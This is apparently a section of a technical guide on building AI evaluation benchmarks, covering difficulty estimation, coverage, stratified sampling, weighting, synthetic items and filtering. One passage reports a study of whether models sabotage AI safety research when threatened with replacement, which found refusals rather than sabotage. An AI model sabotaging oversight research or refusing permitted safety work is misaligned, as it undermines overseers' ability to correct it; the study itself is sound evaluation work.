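An item is hard if even strong models fail it, so the builder has to estimate the strength of the models and the difficulty of the items together. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, do this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, the probability that model $j$ solves item $i$ is

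$$\Pr(Y_{ij} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - b_i)}}$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability and $b_i$ the item's difficulty. For most benchmarks they ran 12 models of very different sizes up to 32 times on each item. They then rescaled the difficulties to run from 0 to 1 and computed two numbers. The *mismatch* is how far, on average, one would have to move the items along the scale to space them evenly. The *largest gap* is the widest stretch of the scale with no item in it.

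| Benchmark | Items | Mismatch | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (school science) | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 |
| AIME24 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 1,000 | 0.080 | 0.027 |

ScienceQA has the most items here but the largest mismatch, because its items cluster together. AIME24's items are more evenly spaced, but there are only 30 of them, so they leave a gap of almost a fifth of the scale. Of 25 benchmarks, ten had a mismatch of at least 0.10 and eight had a gap of at least 0.10.

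Gaps matter most to someone tracking a model during training. Sun and colleagues prove that if a model improves only on difficulties inside a gap, the test can miss the improvement entirely, no matter how many times it is repeated. The mismatch is harder to interpret, because spacing items evenly is only a neutral default for a builder who doesn't know which difficulties matter.

Evidence suggests that a generator may not rate the difficulty of its questions reliably. Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, asked ten models to estimate the difficulty of 1,031 questions from Brazil's ENEM exam. The best models ranked the questions moderately well but systematically underestimated how hard they were. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) found the same tendency in GPT-5.4 on a reading and writing test. Both studies measured difficulty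 for human test takers, and models may be better or worse at estimating difficulty for other models. The Senate calendar question in the previous section was labelled 7 out of 10 for difficulty even though its answer is in one sentence, so there the error was an overestimate. A builder who wants to know the spread of difficulty should run several models on the items.

### Using coverage to steer the generator

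A builder can also track coverage during generation and direct the generator towards what is missing. *CoverSynth* (Sharma, Shanker and colleagues, October 2026) does this for tests of systems that search a company's documents. GPT-5.4 labels each passage with its concepts, and a program groups related concepts into clusters. A planner then works out which passages depend on each other, conflict or stand alone, because these relationships limit the questions one can ask. GPT-5.6 Sol writes each question for a given type of user and purpose, such as comparing two things or finding the cause of a fault.

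When choosing what to write next, the program favours documents with few questions so far, limits how many candidates each source can supply and sets equal quotas for questions with different numbers of dependent steps. It also discourages phrasings and levels of complexity that have already come up too often. Even so, the questions can miss some combinations of purpose (eight kinds), number of documents (one or several) and number of steps (one or several). Of the 32 possible combinations, the 100 answerable questions on TechQA, a set of IBM support notes, covered 28, and the 100 on RepLiQA, a set of invented documents, covered 19.

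Across five collections, the normalized entropy over these combinations was 0.77 to 0.91, compared with 0.35 to 0.70 for existing tests. On a collection of legal documents, two reasonable measures of topic coverage ranked the two generators compared differently. CoverSynth's 150 questions reached every topic cluster, while 150 questions from an earlier generator, MiRAGE, missed 59% of them. Sharma and colleagues also measured the share of documents that belong to at least one cluster with five or more questions, which was 99% for MiRAGE and 76% for CoverSynth. A document usually belongs to several clusters, so a few heavily tested clusters can include almost every document, while CoverSynth had spread its questions more thinly.

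Sharma and colleagues measured each question's difficulty as the share of six systems that failed it, then calculated the skew of these shares. The human-written RepLiQA questions were heavily skewed towards easy (+2.31, where 0 is symmetrical), and the generated ones slightly towards hard (−0.36). The improvement was statistically clear on only two of the five collections. Symmetry is also a weak standard, since questions clustered around medium difficulty would meet it.

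They ran nine systems on RepLiQA and TechQA: three conventional search methods, and two agent programs with each of three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5). On RepLiQA, all nine systems cited every necessary document in every run for 118 of the 130 human-written questions, but for only 12 of the 100 generated ones. This is partly because 72 of the generated questions needed more than one document. But on TechQA, the best system's average score was slightly higher on the generated questions than on the human-written ones.

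The generated tests were better at distinguishing between the Claude models. In all 12 comparisons, the larger model scored higher and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. The human-written tests produced this result in four comparisons, and in one the smaller model scored clearly higher. The generated tests couldn't reliably separate the two agent programs when both ran the same model, and the overall advantage in reliability became uncertain when Sharma and colleagues added three more agent setups. It's also unclear how much of the advantage comes from coverage, because the generated questions differed from the human-written ones in several other ways, including how many documents they required.

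### Fixing the coverage in advance

When no corpus contains the situations of interest, a builder can write down the factors that might matter and combine them in a grid. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, did this at the UK AI Security Institute to test whether models would sabotage AI safety research. Each scenario combines four choices:

- the motivation for the research, such as reducing a model's self-preservation or improving its mathematics
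- the activity, such as generating training data or choosing a monitor
- whether the research is on the tested model itself, which might then face replacement
- whether the tested model works alone or with a user

The grid lets the builder change one factor while keeping the others fixed, which is rarely possible with a collection of incident reports. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage in the four models they tested, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help. Removing the threat of replacement did not change the overall refusal rate, but using ordinary motivations instead of safety-related ones lowered it a lot.

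A grid contains only what its designers thought of, and Souly and colleagues acknowledge that models might attempt sabotage in research activities the grid leaves out. A scenario can also end up testing something other than what its cell specifies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user and the tools, with instructions to look for misalignment, and it sometimes turned a harmless mathematics task into one about solving students' homework instead of teaching them. The tested models sometimes refused that version, so Souly and colleagues added sets of scenarios without the pressure from these instructions.

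### Missing categories and missing documents

All of these measures rely on a set of categories or an embedding, and the choice can favour one test over another. CoverSynth scored 0.98 or 0.99 for balance across types of user, but it had inferred those types itself, and Sharma and colleagues sorted the older tests' questions into them afterwards. An embedding can also group items by the wrong property. When Su and colleagues used one designed for writing style, the measures couldn't detect differences in topic. Even a good topic embedding may be unsuitable for a test of behaviour, because twenty scenarios set in hospitals, banks and power stations would look varied even if they all tested whether the model reports a dishonest manager.

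Calculations on a corpus also cannot reveal a topic that the corpus lacks. Before generating questions, Sharma and colleagues reduced RepLiQA to company policies, one of its 17 topics. By the five-question measure, their questions covered 98% of the documents, but this counts only the 275 documents they had selected. The invented corpus has no reports on transport, so a test built from it could score perfectly on every measure here with no transport items. Incident reports also exist only where somebody noticed a problem and wrote it down. To find such gaps, the builder needs a list of situations from outside the corpus, such as a description of the target population by people who work in it.

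## Sampling source documents by domain

Most collections of documents contain far more on some subjects than on others, often for reasons unrelated to how much each subject matters. Some fields publish more. People also report a harm more often if it is easy to notice and the victim knows where to complain. Large sources are also repetitive. For *SAFEBUILD-BENCH*, a test of whether models can spot dangers on building sites, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) gathered more than 100,000 photographs with inspection notes from over 50 locations between July and November 2025. They describe much of this archive as repetitive and low-risk, with few serious hazards.

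Sampling documents at random carries their domain imbalance over into the test. In the invented example, a random sample of 200 of the 1,000 reports has an 11% chance of containing none about energy.

Cui and colleagues instead picked records deliberately. A small vision model (Qwen2.5-VL-3B) described the hazards in each picture. A program then favoured pictures where the model had low confidence in its description, while limiting how many similar ones it chose. Safety experts reviewed the candidates, which became 3,314 items in 19 hazard categories. This is a sensible way to find rare dangers, but the builder can't use a model's score on the items to estimate its score on the whole archive, because the program didn't choose records with known probabilities. Stratified sampling with a random draw inside each domain would allow that estimate.

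### How many items each domain gets

Suppose domain $h$ has $N_h$ of the corpus's $N$ reports, there are $H$ domains, and the test will have $n$ items. The standard rules for dividing the items are

$$n_h^{\text{prop}} = n\,\frac{N_h}{N}, \qquad n_h^{\text{equal}} = \frac{n}{H}, \qquad n_h^{\text{Neyman}} = n\,\frac{N_h\sigma_h}{\sum_j N_j\sigma_j}$$

Proportional allocation gives each domain items according to its share of the corpus, while equal allocation gives every domain the same number. Neyman allocation gives a domain more items if it is larger or if the tested model's scores there vary more, as measured by their standard deviation $\sigma_h$. If items are scored right or wrong and the model's average in domain $h$ is $p_h$, then $\sigma_h = \sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$. This is zero when the model gets everything right or everything wrong, and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when it gets half right.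 *TS-Neyman* (2026) explains that Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate of the overall average for a fixed number of items.

Liu, Liu and colleagues also tested a compromise that makes $n_h$ proportional to the square root of $N_h$ (*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, 2026).

Suppose a model's true scores on the invented test are 0.9 on software, 0.8 on health, 0.6 on finance and 0.4 on energy. If each domain has weight $w_h$ in the average, here its share of the corpus, the standard error is

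$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_h \frac{w_h^2\,\sigma_h^2}{n_h}}$$

| Allocation | Software | Health | Finance | Energy | SE of corpus average | SE of energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 120 | 50 | 28 | 2 | 0.0255 | 0.35 |
| Neyman | 102 | 56 | 39 | 3 | 0.0250 | 0.28 |
| Square root | 89 | 57 | 43 | 11 | 0.0255 | 0.15 |
| Equal | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0.0307 | 0.07 |

Proportional allocation gives energy only two items, so a model can only score 0, 0.5 or 1 and the builder learns almost nothing about that domain. Equal allocation gives energy 50 items, which reduces the standard error of the energy score from 0.35 to 0.07 and makes the corpus average only slightly less precise. The 0.07 is too low, because the calculation treats items as independent and the 50 items have to come from ten reports. The square-root rule is a good compromise for this corpus. It estimates the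 corpus average as precisely as proportional allocation does, and it takes only 11 energy items, about one per report.

Neyman allocation barely improves the estimate of the corpus average here, because the standard deviations differ little, from 0.30 on software to 0.49 on finance and energy. Liu and colleagues found larger but still modest gains on MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of 3,000 exam questions. They grouped the questions by how much a small model's answers varied over ten attempts, rather than by subject. The small model was Qwen 3.5 2B. They then estimated the score of the larger Qwen 3.5 9B from samples of 50 to 800 questions. Compared with purely random sampling, the mean squared error was 91.4% as large with proportional allocation, 90.9% with equal, 86.3% with square-root and 82.8% with Neyman. Neyman allocation therefore reduced the typical error, which is the square root of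 the mean squared error, by only 9%.

The 82.8% figure also relies on the true standard deviations, which a builder could learn only by running the tested model on every item. A small trial can provide estimates, but *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a result by Cai and Rafi that noise from such a trial can make Neyman allocation less efficient than a balanced one. For example, a model that gets 90% of software items right has about a 35% chance of a perfect score on a ten-item trial. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and the formula assigns no items to software, which makes up 60% of the corpus.

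Liu and colleagues prevented this by estimating the standard deviations from the small model's consistency and adding a constant to each. Their version averaged 83.7%, close to the ideal. With 100 questions it beat the ideal, 80.7% to 85.7%, so differences of a few points in these results may be noise. A benchmark that will test many models also faces the difficulty that each model has its own standard deviations and therefore its own best allocation.

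### Weighting the scores

Equal allocation changes what the plain average means. With 50 items per domain, the model in the example averages 0.675. To get the corpus average, the builder multiplies each domain's average score $\bar{y}_h$ by that domain's share of the corpus and adds up the results:

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_h N_h\,\bar{y}_h = 0.60(0.9) + 0.25(0.8) + 0.14(0.6) + 0.01(0.4) = 0.828$$

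Each software item now counts 2.4 times as much as it would in the unweighted average, and each energy item 0.04 times as much.

Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is right on average for any allocation, as long as every group has at least one item and the draw within each group is random. Every document in a group has the same chance of selection, so the group's sample average is right on average. The sum of these averages, each multiplied by its group's share of the corpus, is therefore also right on average. If a group has no items, its term is missing from the sum, and no weight can replace it.

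The corpus average is useful only if the domain shares in the corpus match those in real use, which may be quite different. Suppose hospitals will use the tested model, and the builder expects 60% of the situations in which they use it to concern health, 20% finance, 10% software and 10% energy, such as failures of backup power. With these weights the model scores 0.73. The balanced test estimates this score with a standard error of 0.038, compared with 0.052 for the proportional test, where just two energy items carry a tenth of the weight. A balanced test is therefore a good choice for a builder who doesn't yet know the real shares or expects them to change.

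The weights can also change which of two models scores higher. A second model that scores 0.85 on software, 0.8 on health and 0.7 on both finance and energy beats the first by 0.76 to 0.675 with equal weights, but loses by 0.815 to 0.828 with corpus weights. The builder should fix the weights before seeing any results, and publish the score for each domain so that readers can apply their own weights.

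Weighting questions can also reintroduce an imbalance. When several generated questions are nearly identical, *YourBench* keeps one and weights it by the size of the group it came from, on the assumption that models generate more questions about more important points. That may be true within one document, but in a corpus where large sources repeat themselves, the same weighting would give material more weight for being repeated.

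### Balancing in practice

*YourBench* takes its documents from Tempora-0325, a collection of 7,368 public documents published after March 1, 2025. The main experiments used a balanced subset covering eight source categories: government, corporate, legal, medical, sports, news, blogs and miscellaneous. According to the dataset's description, *Tempora*, this subset has 250 documents, or about 31 per category, while the processed but unbalanced version has 5,599. Balancing therefore left out more than 95% of the processed documents. That was reasonable for comparing generators, since they all received the same mix, but 31 documents are a weak basis for conclusions about any one category.

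The mix of domains in the unbalanced version reflects the public documents that the collectors found, and they preferred sources whose facts they could verify. According to the same description, this version mirrors the real-world distribution of domains, but the documents that people give to a model at work may be distributed very differently.

In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) set the balance of domains before generating any scenarios. They aimed for 500 scenarios in which a simulated user talks to a model for ten turns, to test whether the model gives in to the user or becomes cold and dismissive. Each scenario fills a slot with a set domain, severity and rule of good behaviour. For each slot, a program chooses with equal probability among up to eight sources that have posts in the domain, such as Stack Exchange or a collection of Reddit posts, and then picks a random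 post in that domain from the chosen source. Gemini 3.8 Flash then writes a new scenario loosely inspired by the post.

If $S_h$ sources have posts in domain $h$ and source $s$ has $N_{hs}$ of them, the chance of drawing a particular post is

$$\Pr(\text{post}) = \frac{1}{S_h}\cdot\frac{1}{N_{hs}}$$

Suppose one forum has 10,000 posts about family life and another has 100. Each forum is equally likely to supply the next seed, so each post on the small forum is 100 times as likely to be chosen as one on the large forum. This stops the large forum from dominating the domain, but it also gives the small forum's users, whose concerns may be unusual, as much influence as everyone on the large one.

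The six domains had 81 to 86 scenarios each, but within domains the scenarios were spread less evenly across sources. In the domain of family, friends and social life, 23 scenarios came from general Reddit submissions and eight from each of three other sources. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. Some sources may have had too few suitable posts, or a later filter may have removed more from some sources than from others.

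Domain balance affects the main results of FIGS because the tested models failed most often in the family domain and least often in science and technology. Under an ordinary prompt, the rate at which models gave in to the user ranged from 26.2% of scenarios for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates are for a roughly equal mix of the six domains. A company whose users mostly ask about technology should give those scenarios more weight, and would probably get lower rates.

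Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *SoSBENCH*, balanced the finished test instead. They started from terms that official regulations and standards identify as hazardous, and used GPT-4o-mini to write new harmful requests around them. After automated checks and manual inspection, they sampled 500 of the remaining requests in each of six sciences (chemistry, biology, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology), for a total of 3,000.

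They deliberately left the types of harm uneven. They argue that chemistry rarely involves fraud or privacy violations, so forcing such cases into it would produce contrived requests. FIGS could fill every combination of rule, domain and severity because people can press for agreement on almost any subject. A builder whose categories combine less naturally should balance the one that matters most.

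Jiang and colleagues also made a smaller version with 50 requests per science, which ranked models almost exactly as the full test did (a rank correlation of 0.99). Some of this agreement is expected because the smaller test is a subset of the full one. The smaller test is much less useful for comparing sciences. If a model complies with half the requests in one science, the standard error is about two percentage points with 500 requests and seven with 50.

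### Errors in the domain labels

All of these methods depend on the domain labels. Fixed rules labelled the seed posts for 237 of the 500 FIGS scenarios. For example, a post from a relationship advice forum was labelled "intimate relationships", and keyword rules could override the label in forums that covered many topics. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model, labelled the seed posts for the other 263. Either method can mislabel a post. Someone might ask a relationship forum about a mortgage, for instance. Labelling errors matter less in FIGS because the generator also receives the domain as an instruction and makes up a new story. When items have to agree with their documents, a mislabelled document usually leads to a mislabelled item.

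Labelling errors distort the scores of small domains most. Suppose a model labels the invented corpus, recognizes nine of the ten energy reports and mistakes 1% of the other 990 reports for energy. About 99% of its labels are correct, yet ten of the 19 reports it labels as energy are about something else. The tested model does well on most of those ten, so its apparent energy score is about 0.63 instead of 0.40. Equal allocation makes this worse, because about 26 of the 200 items would come from the ten mislabelled reports, compared with about two under proportional allocation.

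The remedy takes little work for a small domain, because one person can read all 19 reports. The missing energy report is harder to find among the other 981, although a keyword search might work.

Some documents also fit several categories equally well. The sample entry in *Tempora* is a *Guardian* article about a French rugby captain's ruptured knee ligaments, which could count as sports, news or even medical. The builder needs a written rule for such cases, because otherwise the size of each domain depends partly on which person or model did the labelling.

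### Drawing after filtering

If the builder writes one item from each of 50 reports per domain, later checks may leave fewer than 50 items, and may reject more in some domains than in others. A safer method is to generate a surplus in every domain, filter it and then draw the final items, as Bergamaschi and colleagues did when they took their 3,200 medical scenarios from a pool of 32,653. If the builder expects a share $r_h$ of the candidates in a domain to survive, they need about $n_h / r_h$ candidates to get $n_h$ items. At a 60% survival rate, for example, they need about 84 candidates for 50 items, plus a few more in case fewer survive than expected.

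Pulipaka and colleagues also protected the balance between domains by producing two candidates for every slot and keeping one. They ran both with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the tested model and kept the one it failed, or picked at random if it failed both or neither. Selecting within a slot can't change the number of scenarios per domain, but this method makes the test harder than a random choice would.

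Weights can't correct for a filter like that, because they restore each domain's share of the total without accounting for which items the filter removed within the domain. If a reviewer tends to reject the hardest energy items, the tested model's energy score will be too high even if the builder ends up with exactly 50 energy items.

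## Adding items where a domain is thin

Equal allocation requires 50 energy items, but the invented corpus has only ten energy reports. The builder can look for more reports, write several items from each, rewrite items from other domains, or turn safety rules into scenarios. Any of these can produce 50 items, but they add very different things to the test.

*Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) discusses training data, but its reasoning also applies to tests. Data that a model generates from an existing dataset can't add new information about the population of interest, so it can't make up for a group the dataset leaves out. An outside source can help if it contains relevant information. The paper counts other institutions' records, expert knowledge and pretrained language models as outside sources. A generator that invents an energy incident therefore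 adds information, but only what it learned about energy in training.

More reports are the most valuable addition, because each one describes an incident with real causes and circumstances. For energy, regulators and grid operators would be obvious sources. However, finding reports takes time, and a new source can change what the domain covers. If the 10 original reports concern backup power in hospitals and 40 new ones concern wind farms, the energy score will mostly reflect wind farms.

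### Several items from one report

Writing five items from each of the ten reports adds more details of the same ten incidents. A tested model that misunderstands an incident may fail all five items about it, so the builder learns less from them than from five items about different incidents. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the *design effect*. If each report supplies $m$ items, and $\rho$ is the correlation between a model's scores on two items from the same report, then

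$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{ind}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $n_{\text{ind}}$ is the number of independent items that would give an equally precise average. With a correlation of 0.3, five items per report give a design effect of 2.2. The 50 items then carry the information of about 23 independent ones, and the standard error of the energy score rises from 0.07 to 0.10.

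| Energy reports | Items per report | Total items | Equivalent independent items | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 23 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 30 | 0.09 |
| 25 | 2 | 50 | 38 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 0.07 |

Items written from ten reports can't give more information than $10/0.3$, or about 33, independent items, however many the builder writes. Finding 15 more reports and writing two items from each of the 25 would give more information than that with only 50 items.

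The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption. A builder can estimate the actual value by running models on the items and comparing how much item scores vary within reports and between reports. The correlation will probably be high if the generator keeps writing items about the same fact, and lower if the items cover different parts of the incident.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, took the strictest view, which amounts to assuming a correlation of 1 between variants of the same base scenario. They studied which instruction an AI agent follows when several conflict, and had Claude Opus 5 agents write 1,080 scenarios. Their authoring guide defines the effective sample size as the number of distinct base scenarios, so fifty variants of one scenario count as one item. The agents had to write scenarios one at a time, without templates, and give each its own underlying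 situation. Some had no command-line tools, so they could not generate variants with a script.

Laddha and colleagues collected almost 1.9 million scored replies from 14 models, but calculated their margins of error by repeatedly resampling the scenarios, not the replies. The builder of the invented test could resample reports in the same way, although with only ten reports the margins of error would probably still be too small.

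### Moving items from another domain

Changing an existing item's domain takes little work, and it can fix the counts without adding any knowledge of the new domain. Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026), in *SynAE*, show what can go wrong. They started with 225 conversations in which a user asks an assistant to recommend tourist attractions. To create a gap, they discarded about 90% of the conversations involving cultural, culinary, guided or sporting attractions. They then tried to fill the gap in two ways.

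The quick fix, relabelling, swapped keywords in the user's request. The other method used NVIDIA's NeMo Data Designer, a tool for generating synthetic data, to write new conversations about the missing types. It was run with Llama 3.1 8B, Nemotron Nano 9B and GPT-4o-mini, which are now far behind the best models. Validity measures whether the assistant's tool calls and final answer do what the user asked, fidelity measures resemblance to the real data, and diversity measures variety.

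| Dataset | Cultural | Culinary | Guided | Sporting | Validity | Fidelity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed data | 2.2% | 4.4% | 5.0% | 4.4% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Relabelling | 9.5% | 11.0% | 9.5% | 8.7% | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| NeMo with Llama | 11.6% | 7.2% | 6.7% | 5.1% | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| NeMo with Nemotron | 12.8% | 9.7% | 8.2% | 5.6% | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| NeMo with GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 9.4% | 6.1% | 7.7% | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.70 |

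Relabelling raised the four types' combined share the most, from 16% to 39%, but it damaged many of the conversations. After the swap, a user might ask for sporting attractions in Canada and the assistant would still reply, "Do you prefer *museums* or *concerts*?" The tool calls and final answer no longer matched the request either.

The new conversations avoided this problem, and those from GPT-4o-mini brought diversity close to the 0.72 of the original data. But the generators didn't add only what was missing. With Llama, the share of art attractions rose from 17% to 27%, although art was already common. In the fidelity column, the skewed data score a perfect 1.00, which suggests that they served as the reference. If so, fully repairing the skew would lower a method's fidelity score.

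In the invented corpus, the builder might take a software report about a failed update at a clinic and replace the clinic with a power station. The result would count as an energy item but would still test knowledge of software updates. A strong model could rewrite the whole incident to fit a power station, but the new details would come from the model and not from any report.

### Writing items from rules and standards

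Some domains are thin because people rarely report what goes wrong in them. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *ICAT* when they built a test for video generators. Developers increasingly use these generators to simulate the results of a robot's actions. Each of the 909 items gives the generator a starting picture and an instruction, such as dropping frozen food into hot oil. People then judge whether the video shows the dangerous result.

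Lai and colleagues used 61 sources of safety standards and guidance, including material from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, to cover frequent accidents that people seldom report. These sources supplied 308 of the 350 risk records behind the test, and 27 sources of incident reports supplied the other 42. Each record includes what triggers the danger, what happens, how to prevent it and where the information comes from.

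A standard usually describes safe practice, so a model has to work out what accident could follow from breaking it. The model identifies what the rule protects against and looks for the smallest breach a robot could commit. For example, the guidance for metal fires is to use dry powder and avoid water, so the breach is putting water on burning magnesium. The case has to cite the original clause and keep the same physical mechanism, which prevents the model from adding an unrelated explosion. GPT-5.1 then writes the scenario from the five records most similar to the requested setting and robot.

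The records made the scenarios more realistic. When five models from 2025 wrote cases without them, people judged 26% of the cases infeasible, compared with 14% when the models had the records. The average score for how well the evidence supported the cases also rose with the records, from 0.56 to 0.69. This increase is weaker evidence of realism, because people judged both sets of cases against the same records, which the models had seen when writing only one of the sets.

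Three safety experts also compared 300 finished cases with their sources. They checked whether the picture and instruction gave enough information, whether the expected outcome was physically justified, and whether its severity was right. A majority of the experts approved 251 cases on all three points. This is good evidence that rules can produce physically sound scenarios, but it doesn't show how common such accidents are. Lai and colleagues state that the source counts aren't statistically representative of real accidents. They also warn that items sharing a record may not be independent, which would make their margins of error too narrow.

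For the energy domain, a builder might start from the rule that electricians must test a circuit before touching it. In the scenario, an AI agent that schedules maintenance has to decide whether to send in a crew before the test result arrives. This adds a hazard that may not appear in any of the ten reports. A rule doesn't come with the context of a real incident, so the generator has to add details such as earlier false alarms or contradictory paperwork, like the extra alerts in the wrong-dose scenario.

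### Letting a model plan the additions

CoverSynth uses fixed quotas to steer generation towards gaps. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for part of this steering. It tests whether image generators refuse requests for pictures that would help someone cause harm, such as forged records or diagrams of dangerous procedures. Its categories combine five harmful functions with ten risk domains, giving 50 possible pairs.

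GPT-5.4, in the role of "Coverage Planner", reads the category definitions, the current counts and targets, and summaries of existing scenarios, then proposes one pair and a direction for a new scenario. Its instructions are to distinguish a pair with no items from one whose items are too alike, to explain which gap the proposal would fill, and not to assume that a scenario is missing from the whole dataset just because it isn't in the summaries. In later roles, GPT-5.4 works out the scenario, writes the request and reviews it. Five people then judge each surviving request, and at least four must accept it.

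The planner also has instructions not to force a combination "solely to equalize category counts". This avoids contrived requests, as in SoSBENCH, but doesn't guarantee balance. Zhu and colleagues kept 669 of 750 candidates, and the final distribution is uneven, with medical and health misguidance as the largest domain. The published counts cover functions and domains separately, so they don't show which of the 50 pairs are still thin.

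A planner could help with the energy items by detecting that, for example, 30 of them already concern failed backup generators. It can't supply facts about other energy incidents, so the builder still has to give the language model new reports or rules, or rely on what the model learned in training.

### Checking whether the additions helped

If most energy items are synthetic and most software items come from reports, a model's low score on energy may reflect how the builder made the items rather than the domain. Wang and colleagues ran three agents on the original attraction conversations and on two synthetic sets from Nemotron. The synthetic sets differed only in temperature, which controls how random the generator's output is.

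| Dataset | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversations | 100% | 64% | 96% |
| Synthetic, temperature 0.1 | 100% | 56% | 64% |
| Synthetic, temperature 0.5 | 100% | 32% | 30% |

All three sets involve recommending attractions, yet Agent 3's score fell from 96% to 30%, slightly below Agent 2's. Some of the drop may come from mistakes in the generated reference answers, because the scores depend on agreement with those answers. If the second synthetic set had been the only data for a thin domain, a builder would have wrongly concluded that Agent 3 was weak there.

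The builder can separate the two explanations by also writing synthetic items for a well-supplied domain. Suppose a model scores 0.9 on items from software reports but 0.6 on software items written from rules. If it scores 0.4 on energy items written from rules, its score on real energy incidents might be closer to 0.7. This estimate assumes that writing items from rules lowers scores by the same amount in both domains, which may not be true. The builder should at least record the origin of every item and publish a separate score for each origin.

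Testing that assumption requires real energy incidents, which the builder lacks. Kulynych and colleagues call this a circular dependency, because people use synthetic data when they have too little data from the target population, but without such data they can't tell whether the synthetic data helped. Their analysis leaves out simulated data for evaluating models, but the same problem arises there because a benchmark score estimates how a model would do on real cases.

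The invented corpus shows how tight the circle is. Suppose the builder writes one item from each of the ten energy reports, which gives a standard error of about 0.155, and then adds 40 independent synthetic items, which reduces it to about 0.07. If the model's true average on the synthetic items differs from its average on real incidents by $b$, the combined average is off by $0.8b$, because four fifths of the items are synthetic. The additions reduce the expected squared error only if

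$$(0.8\,b)^2 + 0.07^2 < 0.155^2$$

which means that $b$ must be smaller than about 17 percentage points. The builder can estimate $b$ by comparing scores on the two groups of items, but with only ten real items that estimate has a standard error of about 17 points itself. Even if the two groups' scores look similar, the synthetic items may be making the energy score worse.

Statistical methods such as prediction-powered inference can use a small real sample to correct the bias from synthetic values, but according to Kulynych and colleagues, most such methods apply when real cases lack some values, not when a model has invented whole cases. They also point out that a developer may have hundreds of real cases, enough to check the effect of synthetic training data but too few to train on. A test builder with a few hundred real energy incidents would gain less from synthetic data, because the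 real incidents would be enough to write the 50 items.

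## Checks by fixed rules

A program first checks the generator's candidates against fixed rules. These rules take almost no compute and give the same result every time. It makes sense to run the fastest checks first, so that the slower ones have fewer candidates to process.

### Fields, length and wording

A program can confirm that every required field is present, that a multiple-choice question has the right number of options and that the answer key points to one of them. A builder can't score an item that fails these checks.

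Length limits are almost as simple. *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* describes BloomQA, the benchmark of short stories about broken practices in teaching, dietetics and caregiving. The tested model must pick the broken practice from four or five options. The main text gives a range of 80 to 120 words for the stories. According to the appendix, the program rejected diet stories outside 50 to 100 words and teaching stories outside 40 to 120. Yet one diet story in the appendix, from a set that had supposedly passed the checks, has 144 words, an error that a quick word count of the finished items would have caught.

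An upper limit on length may also improve quality a little. In *YourBench*, human raters were slightly less likely to rate very long questions and answers as valid.

The BloomQA stories also mustn't give away the answer, so a keyword filter rejected any that contained phrases such as "failed to", "ignored the guideline" or "knows she should". It also blocked unrealistic words, such as "magic", and words for things an observer couldn't see, such as "reassured". Three experts then reviewed 50 surviving stories in each domain and found 96% of them acceptable. Most of the failures hinted at the answer in words that weren't on the list, such as "aren't sufficient".

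### How a filter can remove a topic

BloomQA started with 42 teaching practices from James Lang's book *Small Teaching*. For six of them, no story passed the automatic checks, so the finished benchmark covers only 36. This loss doesn't show in the totals, because the benchmark still has 5,000 teaching stories, as many as the other two domains. The expert reviewers couldn't have noticed it either, since they saw only stories that had passed.

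The builders didn't report which six practices failed or which rule was responsible. One likely cause is a conflict between the prompt and the filter. The prompt requires GPT-4o-mini to write about an instructor who "faces challenges implementing the practice" and to show the struggle, but the filter rejects "struggles to", "challenges with" and "difficulty with". The banned words also include "plan", "monitor" and "support", which are hard to avoid in a story about planning a lesson or monitoring students' progress. If the program searches for strings of letters instead of whole words, it also rejects "explanation" because that word contains "plan".

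The same thing could easily happen with the invented corpus. Suppose the builder generates 200 candidates per domain and bans the word "outage" because it often reveals what went wrong. If 180 candidates survive in each of software, health and finance but only ten in energy, the overall retention rate of 69% looks unremarkable, even though the rate for energy is 5%. The builder should therefore calculate the retention rate for each domain and read some of the rejected items wherever it is low. If a rule is the problem, the builder can relax it for that domain or have a person check those items instead.

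### Exact and near duplicates

A program can find exact copies by computing a hash of each text, a short code that is the same whenever the text is the same, and looking for repeated codes. This is much faster than comparing every pair of texts. BloomQA used this method. However, changing a single comma changes the hash, so two stories that differ only in the instructor's name would both pass. This limitation matters in BloomQA because it has about 139 stories for each teaching practice.

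Finding near duplicates requires a measure of similarity. *YourBench* turns each question into an embedding and runs DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points lying close together, with a similarity threshold of 0.9. The program keeps one representative of each cluster, such as the question nearest the middle, and also keeps every question that has no close neighbour. If cluster $C_k$ contained $|C_k|$ questions, its representative gets the weight

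$$w_k = |C_k|$$

and a question without close neighbours gets a weight of 1. The weighted score then approximates the score on the full set before the program removed the duplicates.

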